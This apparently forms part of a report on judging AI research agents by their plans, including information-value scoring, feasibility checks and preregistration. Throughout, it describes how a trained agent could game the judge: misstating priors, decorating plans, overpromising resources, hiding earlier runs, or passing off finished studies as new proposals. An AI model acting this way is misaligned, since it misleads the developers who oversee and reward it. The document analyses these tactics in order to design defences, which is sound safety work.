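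Rewarding results doesn't always lead to this. The group also used the same system for evolutionary search, which keeps the best ideas so far and asks a model for variations and new alternatives. The search raised accuracy on the reasoning problem from a baseline of 48.0% to 69.4%. It used stronger models than the training did, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But search keeps a single excellent idea even if most others fail, whereas the training algorithm favors whatever scores well on average.

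The reinforcement learning runs also used only one prompt per problem, which probably made it easier for the model to settle on a few answers. A plan-only reward doesn't penalize the agent for an idea that would crash, which removes one reason to propose safe ideas. However, model ideas that look good as plans often do worse once someone carries them out.

### How much a study could teach

A judge can check for triviality by calculating how much information a study is expected to provide. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an event has probability *x*, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

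*h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

This is 1 bit at *x* = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain.

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability *p* of being true, and the test has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The chance of a positive result is

*P* = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

The expected information is the uncertainty about the result, minus the part that comes only from the test's own errors:

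information = *h*(*P*) − [*p* × *h*(0.90) + (1 − *p*) × *h*(0.05)],

where *h*(0.90) = 0.469 and *h*(0.05) = 0.286.

For a hypothesis that is 50% likely, *P* is 0.475 and *h*(*P*) is 0.998. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.469 + 0.5 × 0.286 = 0.378 for the test's errors leaves 0.62 bits. For a hypothesis that is 95% likely, *P* is 0.8575 and *h*(*P*) is 0.591. Subtracting 0.95 × 0.469 + 0.05 × 0.286 = 0.460 for the errors leaves only 0.13 bits.

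| Prior probability that the hypothesis is true | Chance of a positive result | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.03 bits |
| 5% | 9% | 0.15 bits |
| 20% | 22% | 0.44 bits |
| 50% | 48% | 0.62 bits |
| 80% | 73% | 0.41 bits |
| 95% | 86% | 0.13 bits |

This is a special case of the model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which a scientist calculates the value of a study from her own beliefs and measures surprise on a logarithmic scale. It also penalises low power. A study with only 39% power, like the earlier example with 64 people per group and a true effect of 0.3, provides about 0.13 bits even when the hypothesis is 50% likely, which is no more than a powerful test of an almost certain hypothesis provides.

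The measure works best for a clear hypothesis with a yes-or-no test. A study that describes something or explores a dataset may have no single prior probability to put into the formula.

### How an agent could inflate the figure

The easiest way to make a safe question look informative is to misstate the prior. An agent that describes a hypothesis that is 95% likely to be true as 50% likely raises the apparent information from 0.13 to 0.62 bits without changing the study. Someone other than the agent should estimate the prior, such as a group of people or models who see the hypothesis but not the agent's background section.

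If these forecasters disagree, the judge should average their probabilities before calculating the information, so that a plan gets credit for resolving a controversy. In the Mars example, each researcher expects to learn nothing, so averaging their individual information scores gives 0. Their average probability of life is 30%, which gives 0.88 bits for an experiment that would settle the question.

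An agent could also propose implausible long shots. These score badly if the agent reports the prior honestly, but it can claim that a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true has a 30% chance, which raises the apparent information from 0.03 to 0.55 bits. Long shots also score well if the judge considers only how informative a positive result would be. With the same test as before, a positive result provides 1.14 bits if the hypothesis was 5% likely, compared with 0.70 bits if it was 50% likely. But the 5% hypothesis will produce a positive result only 9% of the time, and the judge has to account for that.

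An execution audit can test whether the stated priors are accurate, but an agent could get around one that checks only the overall share of positive results. If hypotheses described as 50% likely really are, about 48% of the studies should give positive results. If the hypotheses are nearly certain instead, about 86% should, and a sample of 50 studies would easily reveal the difference. But an equal mix of hypotheses that are 95% likely and 5% likely also gives about 48%, even though the average study provides only 0.14 bits of information. Independent forecasts made before the audit could distinguish the likely hypotheses from the unlikely ones.

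Even an accurate figure doesn't measure a question's importance. Whether the thousandth word of a particular novel has an even number of letters is close to a 50–50 question, so checking would provide about one bit of useless information. But a 5% chance that a common drug is dangerous may be well worth investigating, even if the study is expected to provide only 0.15 bits. Gross and Bergstrom make a similar point about a credible antiviral drug for COVID-19, which could be worth testing even if scientists thought it would probably fail.

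The people who set the research goal should therefore judge importance separately, preferably before they read the agent's case for it. Adding the importance and information scores would let a high information score make up for a worthless question. This can be avoided by setting a minimum standard for importance and then using information to compare the plans that meet it.

### The spread of questions across many plans

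A judge that reads one plan at a time can't detect that the agent has proposed much the same study 119 times, so a developer has to compare many plans.

One approach is to sort plans into types and measure how evenly they are spread. Chen and colleagues used normalised entropy:

spread = −(sum over types of *q* log₂ *q*) ÷ log₂ *K*,

where *q* is the share of plans of a given type and *K* is the number of types. The result is 1 if all types are equally common and 0 if every plan is of the same type. For the seven kinds of research motivation they distinguished, human papers scored 0.926 and the nine models scored between 0.550 and 0.758.

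At regular intervals during training, the developer could collect several hundred plans for the same set of goals, have a model that plays no part in the reward sort them, and compare their spread with that of the untrained agent's plans. The human figure is a less useful target because one laboratory may have good reasons to specialise. An even simpler warning sign is a rise in the share of plans that use the two most common ideas, which went from 40% to 93% in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

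Text similarity is a poor substitute for reading the questions. Sinhahajari and colleagues expected narrow questions to resemble their background papers more closely, but by two standard measures, the human researchers' questions resembled those papers more. Using several models may not add much variety. Chen and colleagues found that ideas from two unrelated models, given the same background, resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

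The developer should leave the spread of questions out of the reward, at least at first. An agent rewarded for variety could ask varied but trivial questions, and the developer would lose the spread as an independent warning sign.

### How likely agents are to play safe

The risk that a plan asks a safe or trivial question depends first on who chooses the question. In training like that of Goel and colleagues, the research goal comes with the task, so the agent can make the question easier only by interpreting the goal narrowly. An agent that sets its own question has much more freedom to choose an easy one.

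An agent trained on plan scores will probably learn to ask safe or trivial questions if the rubric covers only rigour and feasibility, because both are easier to show for a familiar question. If the rubric also rewards novelty, the agent is unlikely to ask obviously trivial questions. The models trained by Wang and colleagues and by Salimi and colleagues both scored higher for novelty after reinforcement learning. The agent is more likely to ask many narrow, similar questions that sound original. Models already produce such questions often, and model judges tend to accept them, so the agent is likely to be rewarded for them from the start of training. This is a forecast, because nobody has yet tracked how trivial an agent's questions become during training on plan scores.

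People tend to avoid projects that might fail. This tendency should be weaker in an agent whose whole reward comes from the plan. It is likely to return if the agent also gets a second reward that depends on the project's success, because the agent then has the same reason to choose safe projects as the model trained by Si and colleagues.

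## Checking whether a well-written plan can be carried out

An agent that never has to run the study it proposes loses nothing by promising more than anyone could deliver. It can ask for 2,000 patients, a panel of native speakers and a dataset that doesn't exist, and each may make the plan look better. In a milder failure, people can carry out the plan, but the study turns out much worse than it looked on paper. The best experiment on the subject is mostly about this second problem.

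### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

In the first stage of the experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared only ideas, before any were carried out. They had 49 experts each write an idea for research on prompting language models, and had an agent write ideas on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know the source gave the agent's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 compared with 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10).

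Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 experts to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the agent's, assigned at random within each expert's preferred topics. The experts had three months, spent 103 hours each on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

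| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | Change | Model ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The model ideas started ahead and finished slightly behind, but the evidence that they finished behind is weak. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the human ideas did significantly better on everything in the table except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, so it is safer to count each project once, and then none of the final differences is significant.

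Nearly all the ideas proved workable in some form. Of the 66 experts who started, 23 dropped out, but only one because the idea was too vague to carry out. But the experts had to repair many of the plans. One idea from a model relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another named two real datasets that lacked the information about speakers that the experiment needed. A third included a baseline that nobody can run on a model whose internals are hidden.

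The most common overreach was asking for human raters. In six of the 24 model ideas, and none of the human ones, the experts replaced a proposed human-rater study with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these plans owed much of its high excitement score to its promise of ratings from native speakers. After the experts dropped those ratings, a reviewer criticised the project for having no manual evaluation.

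### Other explanations for the drop

Such changes alone could have lowered the scores, but when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas that lost their human raters, the scores of the remaining model ideas fell just as far. People working on model ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, which may have hurt the results a little. Reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea.

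Regression to the mean probably explains some of the drop. Review scores are noisy, so ideas that got generous first reviews tend to score lower the second time. The model ideas that experts carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of model ideas in the earlier study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas that were carried out had scored 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 average for their full set. If these differences were all due to luck, they would account for up to 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the model ideas fell further than the human ideas. On novelty, the same calculation gives about 0.1 of 1.04 points. Much of the difference would remain unexplained, although with only 43 projects its size is uncertain.

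Si and colleagues think the main reason is that people who review a plan tend to assume it will work. One reviewer predicted a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once they had results, reviewers also noticed missing baselines and high running costs that they had almost entirely overlooked before. A developer could counter the assumption of success by asking the judge what the study would be worth if the proposed method did no better than the baseline.

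Nobody had trained the agent on plan scores, but it had written 4,000 rough ideas per topic, about 200 of them distinct, and a model had ranked the distinct ones to find the best. Choosing ideas by how they read is a mild form of optimising for a judge, and may have contributed to the drop. Training on plan scores optimises for the judge much more strongly, so the drop could be larger, but no one has tested this by carrying out a trained model's plans.

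For a plan-only reward, the ranking of the plans matters more than the average drop. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for model ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, even a correlation of 0.3 could arise by chance, and disagreement among reviewers could hide a real link. Still, these figures are not evidence that the better-scored plans led to better projects.

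### Trials that can't find their patients

The more serious failure occurs in clinical trials when reviewers approve a plan that the researchers can't complete. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) followed 326 trials that ethics committees in four countries approved in 2012. Researchers stopped 98 of them (30%) early. The most common reason, which applied to 36 trials, was that they couldn't recruit enough patients. The share of trials stopped early was similar among those approved a decade earlier.

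The group also scored each protocol against a 33-item reporting checklist, so the study is also a rough test of a rubric. Trials whose protocols met more items were no less likely to be stopped for poor recruitment, and neither were trials whose protocols included a recruitment forecast. Only 36 trials were stopped for this reason, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect, and the checklist wasn't designed to predict recruitment. But an agent could clearly earn most of the points on a checklist like this with a protocol for a trial that will never recruit enough participants.

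Many trials that finish miss their recruitment forecasts. Of 388 publicly funded British trials in *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials*, 53% reached their original recruitment target and 63% reached their final one. The second figure is higher partly because researchers had lowered some targets, and a third of the trials had extra time to recruit. Of 50 mental-health and neurological trials described in *Opportunities and challenges of delivering digital clinical trials*, only 40% met their original target on time.

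Trials can fall far short of their planned enrollment. Briel, Speich and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of randomized controlled trials discontinued or revised for poor recruitment*, compared 29 trials that had recruited poorly with 48 trials on the same questions that had not. The poorly recruiting trials had planned for a median of 395 patients and enrolled 150. If a trial designed for 80% power enrolls only 38% of its planned patients, as those figures imply, its power falls to about 41%. The other trials planned for 272 patients and enrolled 306, so the questions were answerable.

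Some of this is honest optimism, and some comes from crude forecasting. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* (Marks, Walters and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 10% of trial statisticians said they used a statistical model to predict recruitment.

### When polish costs nothing

Reviewers sometimes treat a polished proposal as a sign of a good idea, and there is a reason why this can work. In Gross and Bergstrom (2019), *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, each researcher has an idea of value *v*, which the funder can't see, and decides how strong a proposal to write. In the paper's numerical examples, a proposal of strength *x* costs

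*c* = *x*² ÷ *v*.

A strong proposal takes less effort to write if the idea is good. Suppose that funding requires a strength of 0.6 and that researchers care only about the value of the science. Someone with an idea worth 0.8 must spend effort worth 0.36 ÷ 0.8 = 0.45 to get funded, which is worthwhile. Someone with an idea worth 0.4 would have to spend 0.90, more than the idea is worth, and so doesn't apply. The proposals separate the better ideas from the worse ones, but writing them takes time away from research. The paper finds that this waste can rival the value of the funded science when few proposals win, although its numbers are illustrative and don't come from data.

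A proposal's strength can still be a useful signal when software makes writing easier. If software cuts the effort of writing any proposal to a hundredth of what it was, both researchers can easily reach a strength of 0.6. But competition then raises the strength required, and at a strength of 6 their efforts are 0.45 and 0.90 again. Something like this may have happened in Australia in 2014, when a funder halved the length of its application and researchers spent more time on it than before.

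A strong proposal is evidence of a good idea only if proposals can keep improving in ways the reviewer can see, and if good ideas remain easier to write up than bad ones. A rubric breaks the first condition because a plan that meets every item can't score any higher. A language model probably weakens the second, since it can write a confident methods section for almost any idea. And if the reward doesn't penalize effort, an agent can polish a proposal for a bad idea without lowering its reward, so no level of polish would be reached only by good ideas.

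Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, in which every proposal above a threshold has the same chance of funding. Similarly, an agent could get the same reward for every plan that passes, so that further polish wouldn't raise its reward. But once most plans pass, the agent would learn little from further training on this reward.

### What AI has done to grant applications

Human applicants can already use language models to polish their proposals with little effort. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained confidential proposals from two large American universities and estimated from the wording of each abstract how much of it a language model had written or revised. They then compared proposals by the same researcher. At the NIH, proposals with high use (the 75th percentile) had about a 4 percentage point higher chance of funding than those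 with low use (the 25th percentile). At the National Science Foundation (NSF), there was no clear difference.

This could mean that polished writing wins grants at the NIH, but the evidence is mixed. NIH grants with higher AI use also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, with no clear increase in highly cited papers. The comparison doesn't rule out that researchers used AI more on projects that were further along. At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were closer to what the agency had recently funded. That is consistent with models producing a narrow range of ideas, but it is weaker evidence about whether the projects were workable.

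AI's effect on the number of applications is easier to see. According to a Federal Register notice, AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications. The NIH responded by limiting each investigator to six per calendar year. The limit took effect on September 25, 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. The NIH also said it wouldn't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work.

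In the contest model, the limit restores a reason to hold back weak ideas, because each one now takes a place that a better idea could have had. A laboratory could similarly limit how many plans an agent may submit for review. The agent would then have to choose, but it could choose only as well as it can judge which plans are workable. The checks below take little effort to pass with a workable plan and much more with an unworkable one, and those that need the fewest resources to run come first.

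### Pricing every step

Suppose a plan compares 5 methods on 4 datasets, with 3 model sizes and 5 random seeds. That makes

5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 300 runs.

If each run takes 8 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor), the study's 300 runs need 2,400 GPU-hours. With an allowance of 500, the agent can complete 62 runs. None of the four numbers looks excessive by itself, and a rubric that gives separate points for several datasets and several seeds would encourage the agent to raise them all.

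| Version of the plan | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 2,400 |
| Same plan with one seed | 60 | 480 |
| 3 methods, 2 datasets, 2 sizes, 5 seeds | 60 | 480 |
| 3 methods, 2 datasets, 2 sizes, 4 seeds | 48 | 384 |

Cutting to one seed keeps the plan's impressive scope, but the plan can no longer measure how much results vary between runs. The third version keeps the seeds and answers a smaller question. Neither leaves room for mistakes. If a fifth of the runs crash and need repeating, 480 GPU-hours become 576, while the last version still fits at about 461.

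An average run time can also hide which runs use the most compute. If the three model sizes take 2, 6 and 16 hours per run, the largest accounts for 1,600 of the original 2,400 GPU-hours. By dropping the largest model and using three seeds instead of five, the agent could keep all the methods and datasets and use only 480 GPU-hours.

The developer should supply measured run times, wages and fees, and let the agent supply only the quantities. If the agent set the run times, it could claim that each run takes 1.6 hours and lower the original plan's estimate to 480 GPU-hours without changing the design.

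For a trial, the scarce resource is often time. The simplest forecast that Marks and colleagues describe is

months needed = participants ÷ (sites × participants per site per month).

Recruiting 400 people at 20 sites takes 20 months if each site recruits one person a month, which is close to the British median of 0.95. It takes 26 months if the sites open steadily over the first year instead of all at once, and 46 months if they also recruit at half the expected rate. The judge should take the rate from earlier trials at similar sites and reject a plan that works only if every site opens on the first day.

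### Testing the data, the tools and the first step

The next step is to check that the resources named in the plan exist. A script can look up each dataset, download a few rows and confirm that the necessary fields are there. Looking up the name isn't enough, since the two datasets without speaker information were real. The script can also check that the software installs and that the models are still available. For anything it can't test, such as access to hospital records or a promised collaborator, the developer needs confirmation from whoever controls the resource. Otherwise, the judge should assume the agent doesn't have it.

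Then someone should run the first step, for example one method on one dataset with the smallest model. This measures the resources the step uses, which can be compared with the budget, and reveals missing files and incompatible tools. Running long tests of every plan in training would take too much compute. One pass through the machine-learning goals of Goel and colleagues, with eight plans per goal, produces almost 55,000 plans, and even a five-minute test of each plan would take about 4,600 GPU-hours. A developer could test a random sample, or only the plans that have passed the checks that need less compute.

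A plan can still fail after its first step succeeds. Of the six trials that Marks and colleagues studied, three had a pilot phase. One met its pilot target but then recruited only 157 of 248 people, while another missed its pilot target but later recruited everyone it needed. If a later step is more likely to fail and is cheap to test, the developer should test that step too, particularly if the agent has learned to put an easy step first.

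The test should affect the reward only through whether the step ran. If the step's findings also count, the agent is again being rewarded for results. Even then, penalizing failed runs can push the agent toward simple plans. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, failed runs scored zero, and the model settled on simple changes that reliably ran. Letting the agent fix a crash before it counts as a failure should reduce this pressure.

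### Restating the plan and stripping it down

A plan can pass all these tests and still leave out how to do the main part of the work. To check for this, a second agent, working only from the text, can turn the plan into a list of tasks, each with its inputs, an action and an output that shows it is finished. The agent must be told to mark every point where it had to invent something, because a capable model will otherwise fill gaps silently, as Salimi and colleagues' judge did when it completed unfinished ideas. Having two agents do this separately also helps, since plans that lead to different task lists are ambiguous.

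The number of gaps in a plan is a poor score by itself. In the execution study, experts had to fill in or change the wording of prompts 13 times for the 19 human ideas and 7 times for the 24 model ideas, yet the model ideas' scores fell further. Missing settings are easy to supply, but a gap in the method is serious because whoever fills it is designing a different study.

Medicine has a similar check, in which the people who would do the work read the plan. In *Clinical research nurse predictions of trial failure, recruitment and retention*, nurses predicted 15 times that a trial would not recruit on time, and were right 13 times. But 18 of the 23 cases ended late, so always predicting delay would have been right more often overall. The nurses' reasons may be more useful than their forecasts. They cited overambitious targets, strict entry criteria and too little time for patients to decide,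 and a second agent could look for all of these.

The last check uses the task list to find decoration. A model removes every sentence that doesn't affect a task, the reason for doing the study or the interpretation of its results, and the judge scores the shorter plan. The difference,

*S*(full plan) − *S*(stripped plan),

is what the agent earned for decoration. A plan that scores 0.9 in full and 0.6 when stripped has probably exploited the judge, unless the stripping removed something useful, so a person should read a few of the pairs. Applying the same procedure to plans by human researchers would show how large a difference is normal.

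Rewriting plans in a uniform style isn't enough. After Si and colleagues did this, experts could tell the agent's ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. But the agent's ideas were still about 30% longer, and their scores still fell more than those of the human ideas once both were carried out. Decoration can also be extra components, such as the message queue and databases in the tool-documentation plan. Stripping a plan down to its tasks won't remove these components, because each one adds tasks, so a better defence is to estimate the time and resources those tasks would need.

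### Whether agents will learn to overpromise

Agents seem more likely to repeat this habit than any other human habit considered so far. An untrained model already did so in the execution study. A quarter of its ideas called for human raters, which the experts then replaced, and at least one such promise had impressed reviewers. This suggests that the risk is high even before training. Experts also marked down Goel and colleagues' trained model for needless complexity.

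The ways agents overpromise will probably change. The execution study used a model from 2024. A current agent can look up a dataset before naming it, so invented datasets should become rare if the agent has search tools and the judge checks that the datasets exist. Compute budgets are also easy to enforce, because the price of a run is measurable. Promises that depend on other people, such as patients agreeing to take part or partners sharing data, are harder to test, so an agent trained with good checks on its code and computing is likely to overpromise mainly about these.

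## Checking whether the proposed study has already been run

A study that someone has already finished would pass most of the checks described so far. It is clearly feasible, and its assumed effect matches the one the researchers found. It can also look like a bold question, because forecasters who haven't seen the result will be unsure of the outcome. An agent could earn a high plan score by running a study first and submitting it as a plan afterwards.

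Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, named this practice PARKing, for preregistering after the results are known. The researcher completes an experiment, possibly after repeating it until it works, and then registers it with an introduction written to fit the results. Yamada thinks this is tempting because it is less risky than inventing data and takes little extra work. For example, someone who has finished an ordinary survey and drafted the paper can register the introduction and method, then recreate the data file with a later date. Yamada concluded that journals and reviewers could not detect this. Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Questionable research practices following pre-registration*, used eight questionable practices to produce support for a made-up hypothesis in a preregistered study.

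PARKing does the most damage when the finished study's result was due to chance. If an agent tests 20 effects that don't exist, each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant. If the agent then registers only that test, a fluke looks like a successful prediction.

### Pilots, existing data and finished studies

Running a pilot study before writing the plan is often good practice. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews registered reports independently of journals, lets authors include pilot studies to estimate an effect or show that a method works. They must publish the pilots and keep them separate from the registered protocol. The proposed study must also be able to answer the question without the pilot results.

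The platform also accepts plans to analyse existing data, provided the authors declare how much of it they have seen, and it grades this exposure on a scale.

| Level | The authors' access to the data |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data don't exist yet |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove they haven't accessed them |
| 4 | The authors certify that they haven't accessed the data, but can't prove it |
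| 3 | They have accessed the data but certify that they haven't looked at them |
| 2 | They have looked at some of the data, but certify that they haven't seen the key variables |
| 1 | They certify that they haven't yet run the planned analysis on the key variables |
| 0 | They already know the outcome, so the study is ineligible |

At Levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to take extra precautions, such as using a stricter significance threshold or an analyst who doesn't know which group is which. A study that uses several datasets gets the lowest level that applies to any of them. Evidence-Based Toxicology's *Preregistration categories* adapts the same scale. At that journal, authors propose a category and the editor makes the final decision.

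PARKing means presenting a Level 0 study as Level 6. The scale can't prevent this by itself, because several levels rely on what the authors declare. When an agent does the research, a developer can replace some of these declarations with access logs. But a log can't establish Level 5 for a well-known public dataset, because the model may have read papers that analysed it, so the agent may know roughly what the data show without having opened the file.

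### What late registration can and can't show

The best human data come from clinical trials, which researchers are supposed to register before enrolling the first patient. In a 2025 follow-up study, Speich and colleagues traced 347 randomised trials that ethics committees approved in 2016. Researchers registered 9.5% of them late and never registered another 5.8%. Late registration was more common among trials without an industry sponsor (14.5%) than among those with one (5.0%). The overall rates were almost the same as for trials approved in 2012.

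*Registered Clinical Trial Trends in East Asia and the United States*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, gives higher figures from a much larger dataset. It used the World Health Organization's registry platform, which listed 7,798 randomised trials for China and 4,619 for the United States in 2023 alone. Depending on the country, 15% to 35% of that year's randomised trials were still unregistered a month after their start date.

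A trial that has enrolled its first patient may still be years from a result, so registering it late isn't the same as PARKing. Of the 39 COVID-19 trials registered late in *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, researchers registered 16 within 30 days of starting, 12 later but before the end, and 11 after the trial was complete. Those 11 are the closest to PARKing, but their dates still showed that they were registered late. These figures don't include trials whose researchers hid the real start date.

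Some start dates do change in suspicious ways. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (Holst and Carlisle, 2024) examined the version histories of 11,908 trials on the American registry. In 235 of them (2.0%), a later change to the start date made a late registration appear to be on time. About two thirds of these changes came after the trial had finished. Of these trials, 113 had a published paper. None of the papers mentioned the change, and 12 explicitly described the trial as prospectively registered. The study found no direct evidence of intent, and some changes may have been corrections. Either way, the current registry entry would have looked normal, and the change could be found only by checking earlier versions.

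Self-certification also works badly. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, found that 60 of 72 authors who had registered late told the journal that they had registered on time. The median delay among late trials in the study was 193 days. Some of these answers may still have been innocent. Authors may have thought that ethics approval counted as registration or that their study wasn't a clinical trial, and American law allows registration up to 21 days after the first enrolment.

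Evidence that researchers seek money for finished work is thinner. For *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, Aubert Bonn and Pinxten (2021) interviewed 56 people involved in research in Flanders. PhD students and researchers said they had heard of applicants winning grants for projects they had already completed, then spending the money on innovative work that would have been hard to fund. This is hearsay, so it doesn't show how common the practice is, but it does suggest a motive. If reviewers prefer safe projects, a finished one is the safest a researcher can offer. The researchers in the study objected that the practice breaks the funding agreement and makes funding even more conservative, because funders then see cautious proposals succeed.

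### What an agent would gain

How much an agent gains from a finished study depends on what happens after the judge scores the plan.

When an agent's job is only to propose a study, running the study first lets it write a better-looking plan, with a realistic effect size, accurate run times and no missing steps. This would be an ordinary pilot, and an improvement, if the agent disclosed it. If the agent hides the earlier run, someone may unknowingly pay to repeat a finished study.

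In a run-unpaid arrangement, the agent also knows it can deliver, having already run the study, which matters if the developer penalises unfinished studies. It could also hand in the old results and use the new compute to try out its next proposal, much as the researchers in Flanders reportedly did with their grants.

The gain is largest in a double-pay arrangement that rewards confirmed hypotheses. In the earlier example of a test with 90% power, an honest agent has a 48% chance of a positive result for a hypothesis that is 50% likely to be true. An agent that has already seen one positive result for the hypothesis has about an 86% chance of getting another from new data, and a 100% chance if it can submit the old data. On average, it would need to test only about two such hypotheses to get that first positive result.

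### Cheap reruns, missing records and remembered results

Yamada expected PARKing to be easiest for well-funded laboratories, because the researcher has to pay for all the experiments that don't work out. For an agent doing computational research, this cost can be close to zero. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) says that running one more version of an experiment on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Failed experiments are still expensive for agents that plan clinical trials or large training runs.

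An agent can also propose a finished study without meaning to deceive. One copy may run an experiment and save a note that the effect was about 0.4, and another copy may later use that number in a proposal without knowing where it came from. Or the agent may lose the record of a run when its working memory fills up and it has to summarise earlier steps. Asking the agent whether it has already run the study won't reliably reveal these cases, even if it answers honestly.

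A third possibility is that the model memorized the result from a published paper. If the agent presents the study as new, it gets credit for a question that someone has already answered, and its correct prediction looks like insight. Strictly speaking, this isn't PARKing, because the agent never ran the study. Knowing the result isn't itself a problem, since researchers are expected to know the literature and a replication that collects new data is a legitimate proposal.

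A developer can check whether a proposed study has already been run by asking a second agent with a search engine to find the published study closest to each plan. The plan should then include an explanation of what it would add to that study. If a plan openly proposes a replication, the developer can judge whether the replication is worthwhile.

### Do rewards built from papers pay for known studies?

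Several of the rewards described earlier compare a plan with a published study. One objection is that they teach a model to propose studies that already exist. This applies most strongly to the reward used by Salimi and colleagues, which gives full marks to a copy of the known study and nothing to a better idea. It applies less to the ten-item rubrics of Goel and colleagues, because a different approach can still meet many of the items.

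The objection is weaker if the model can't recall the paper. The model is given only the problem, so it has to work out a sensible approach, and matching what a successful team did is then reasonable evidence of skill. Students learn from solved problems in the same way. If the model can recall the paper, the same reward reinforces recall instead.

The training algorithm responds only to differences among the eight plans for a goal, so it could strengthen recall most for papers that the model recalls only some of the time. The model learns little if all eight plans draw on a paper, but a lot if only one does. This is an inference from how the rewards work, not a measured effect.

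Using papers that appeared after the model's training data ends removes most of the model's ability to recall them. The date should be that of the first public version, since a preprint may be online for a year before a journal publishes it. The developer also has to block web searches that would find the paper. The supply of suitable papers is limited because each new model has later training data, so a set of 6,872 goals that is safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

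Later papers solve only part of the problem, because the reward still favors whatever a published team chose to do. The model learns to predict the field's next step, which may be fairly obvious. Once in use, the agent will also remember many papers, whatever its training goals were based on.

A developer can estimate how much recall contributes by scoring the model on goals from older and newer papers, both before and after training. If training raises the score by 15 points on older papers and 5 on newer ones, some of the improvement is probably recall. Newer problems may also be harder or less familiar, so the developer needs the pre-training scores on both sets for comparison.

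### The case for preregistering experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro's paper is about researchers who use AI agents as experimental subjects, for instance to see how the agents behave in economic games. These researchers can vary the model, the prompt wording, the settings and the rules for discarding answers, then report only the version that worked. The argument also applies to research agents, which often run the same kind of experiment.

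To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The test crossed nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 versions. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than is typical in humans, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and questions, and the test doesn't show how often researchers exploit it. But an agent that could try all 2,430 versions before registering one could find a version that gives almost any result it wants, then register that result as its prediction.

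Vaccaro proposes a registration form that records the exact model version, the full prompts and the rules for excluding answers. Researchers would also have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and confirm that data collection hasn't begun.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is needed because when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Some economists had argued the opposite, that preregistration has little point for such experiments. Sharing code, which some suggest makes preregistration unnecessary, lets others check whether the reported version works but doesn't show how many other versions failed.

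The hardest objection is that researchers can explore first and register afterwards (PARKing). Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie on the form, but argues that a false statement risks their reputation and leaves a record that others can check. That risk is unlikely to restrain an agent in training. The form is still useful as a list of what to record, but software outside the agent's control should fill in as much of it as possible.

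### Registering before the agent can run anything

The most effective check is to withhold compute and data until the agent has registered its plan. The registry should date the plan and keep every version, because an agent could change the date on its own files.

Agents still need to run pilots, so the developer can give them a small separate allowance. In the earlier example, a study of 48 runs needed 384 GPU-hours, so an allowance of 5% would cover two runs, enough to test the code but not to learn the result. This doesn't work for very cheap experiments. If the whole study costs $1, a pilot allowance of $20 is enough to run it 20 times.

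For studies that take little compute, the developer needs complete run records. The computing system should log every run, including failed and deleted ones, from every copy of the agent that shares files or notes, so that someone can compare the log with the pilots disclosed in the plan. The compute used by the listed runs should also add up to the total supplied. If the system supplied 500 GPU-hours and the listed runs account for 430, the other 70 could have gone to eight unlisted runs of the study. A crashed job or an idle machine could also explain the gap, so it should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic penalty.

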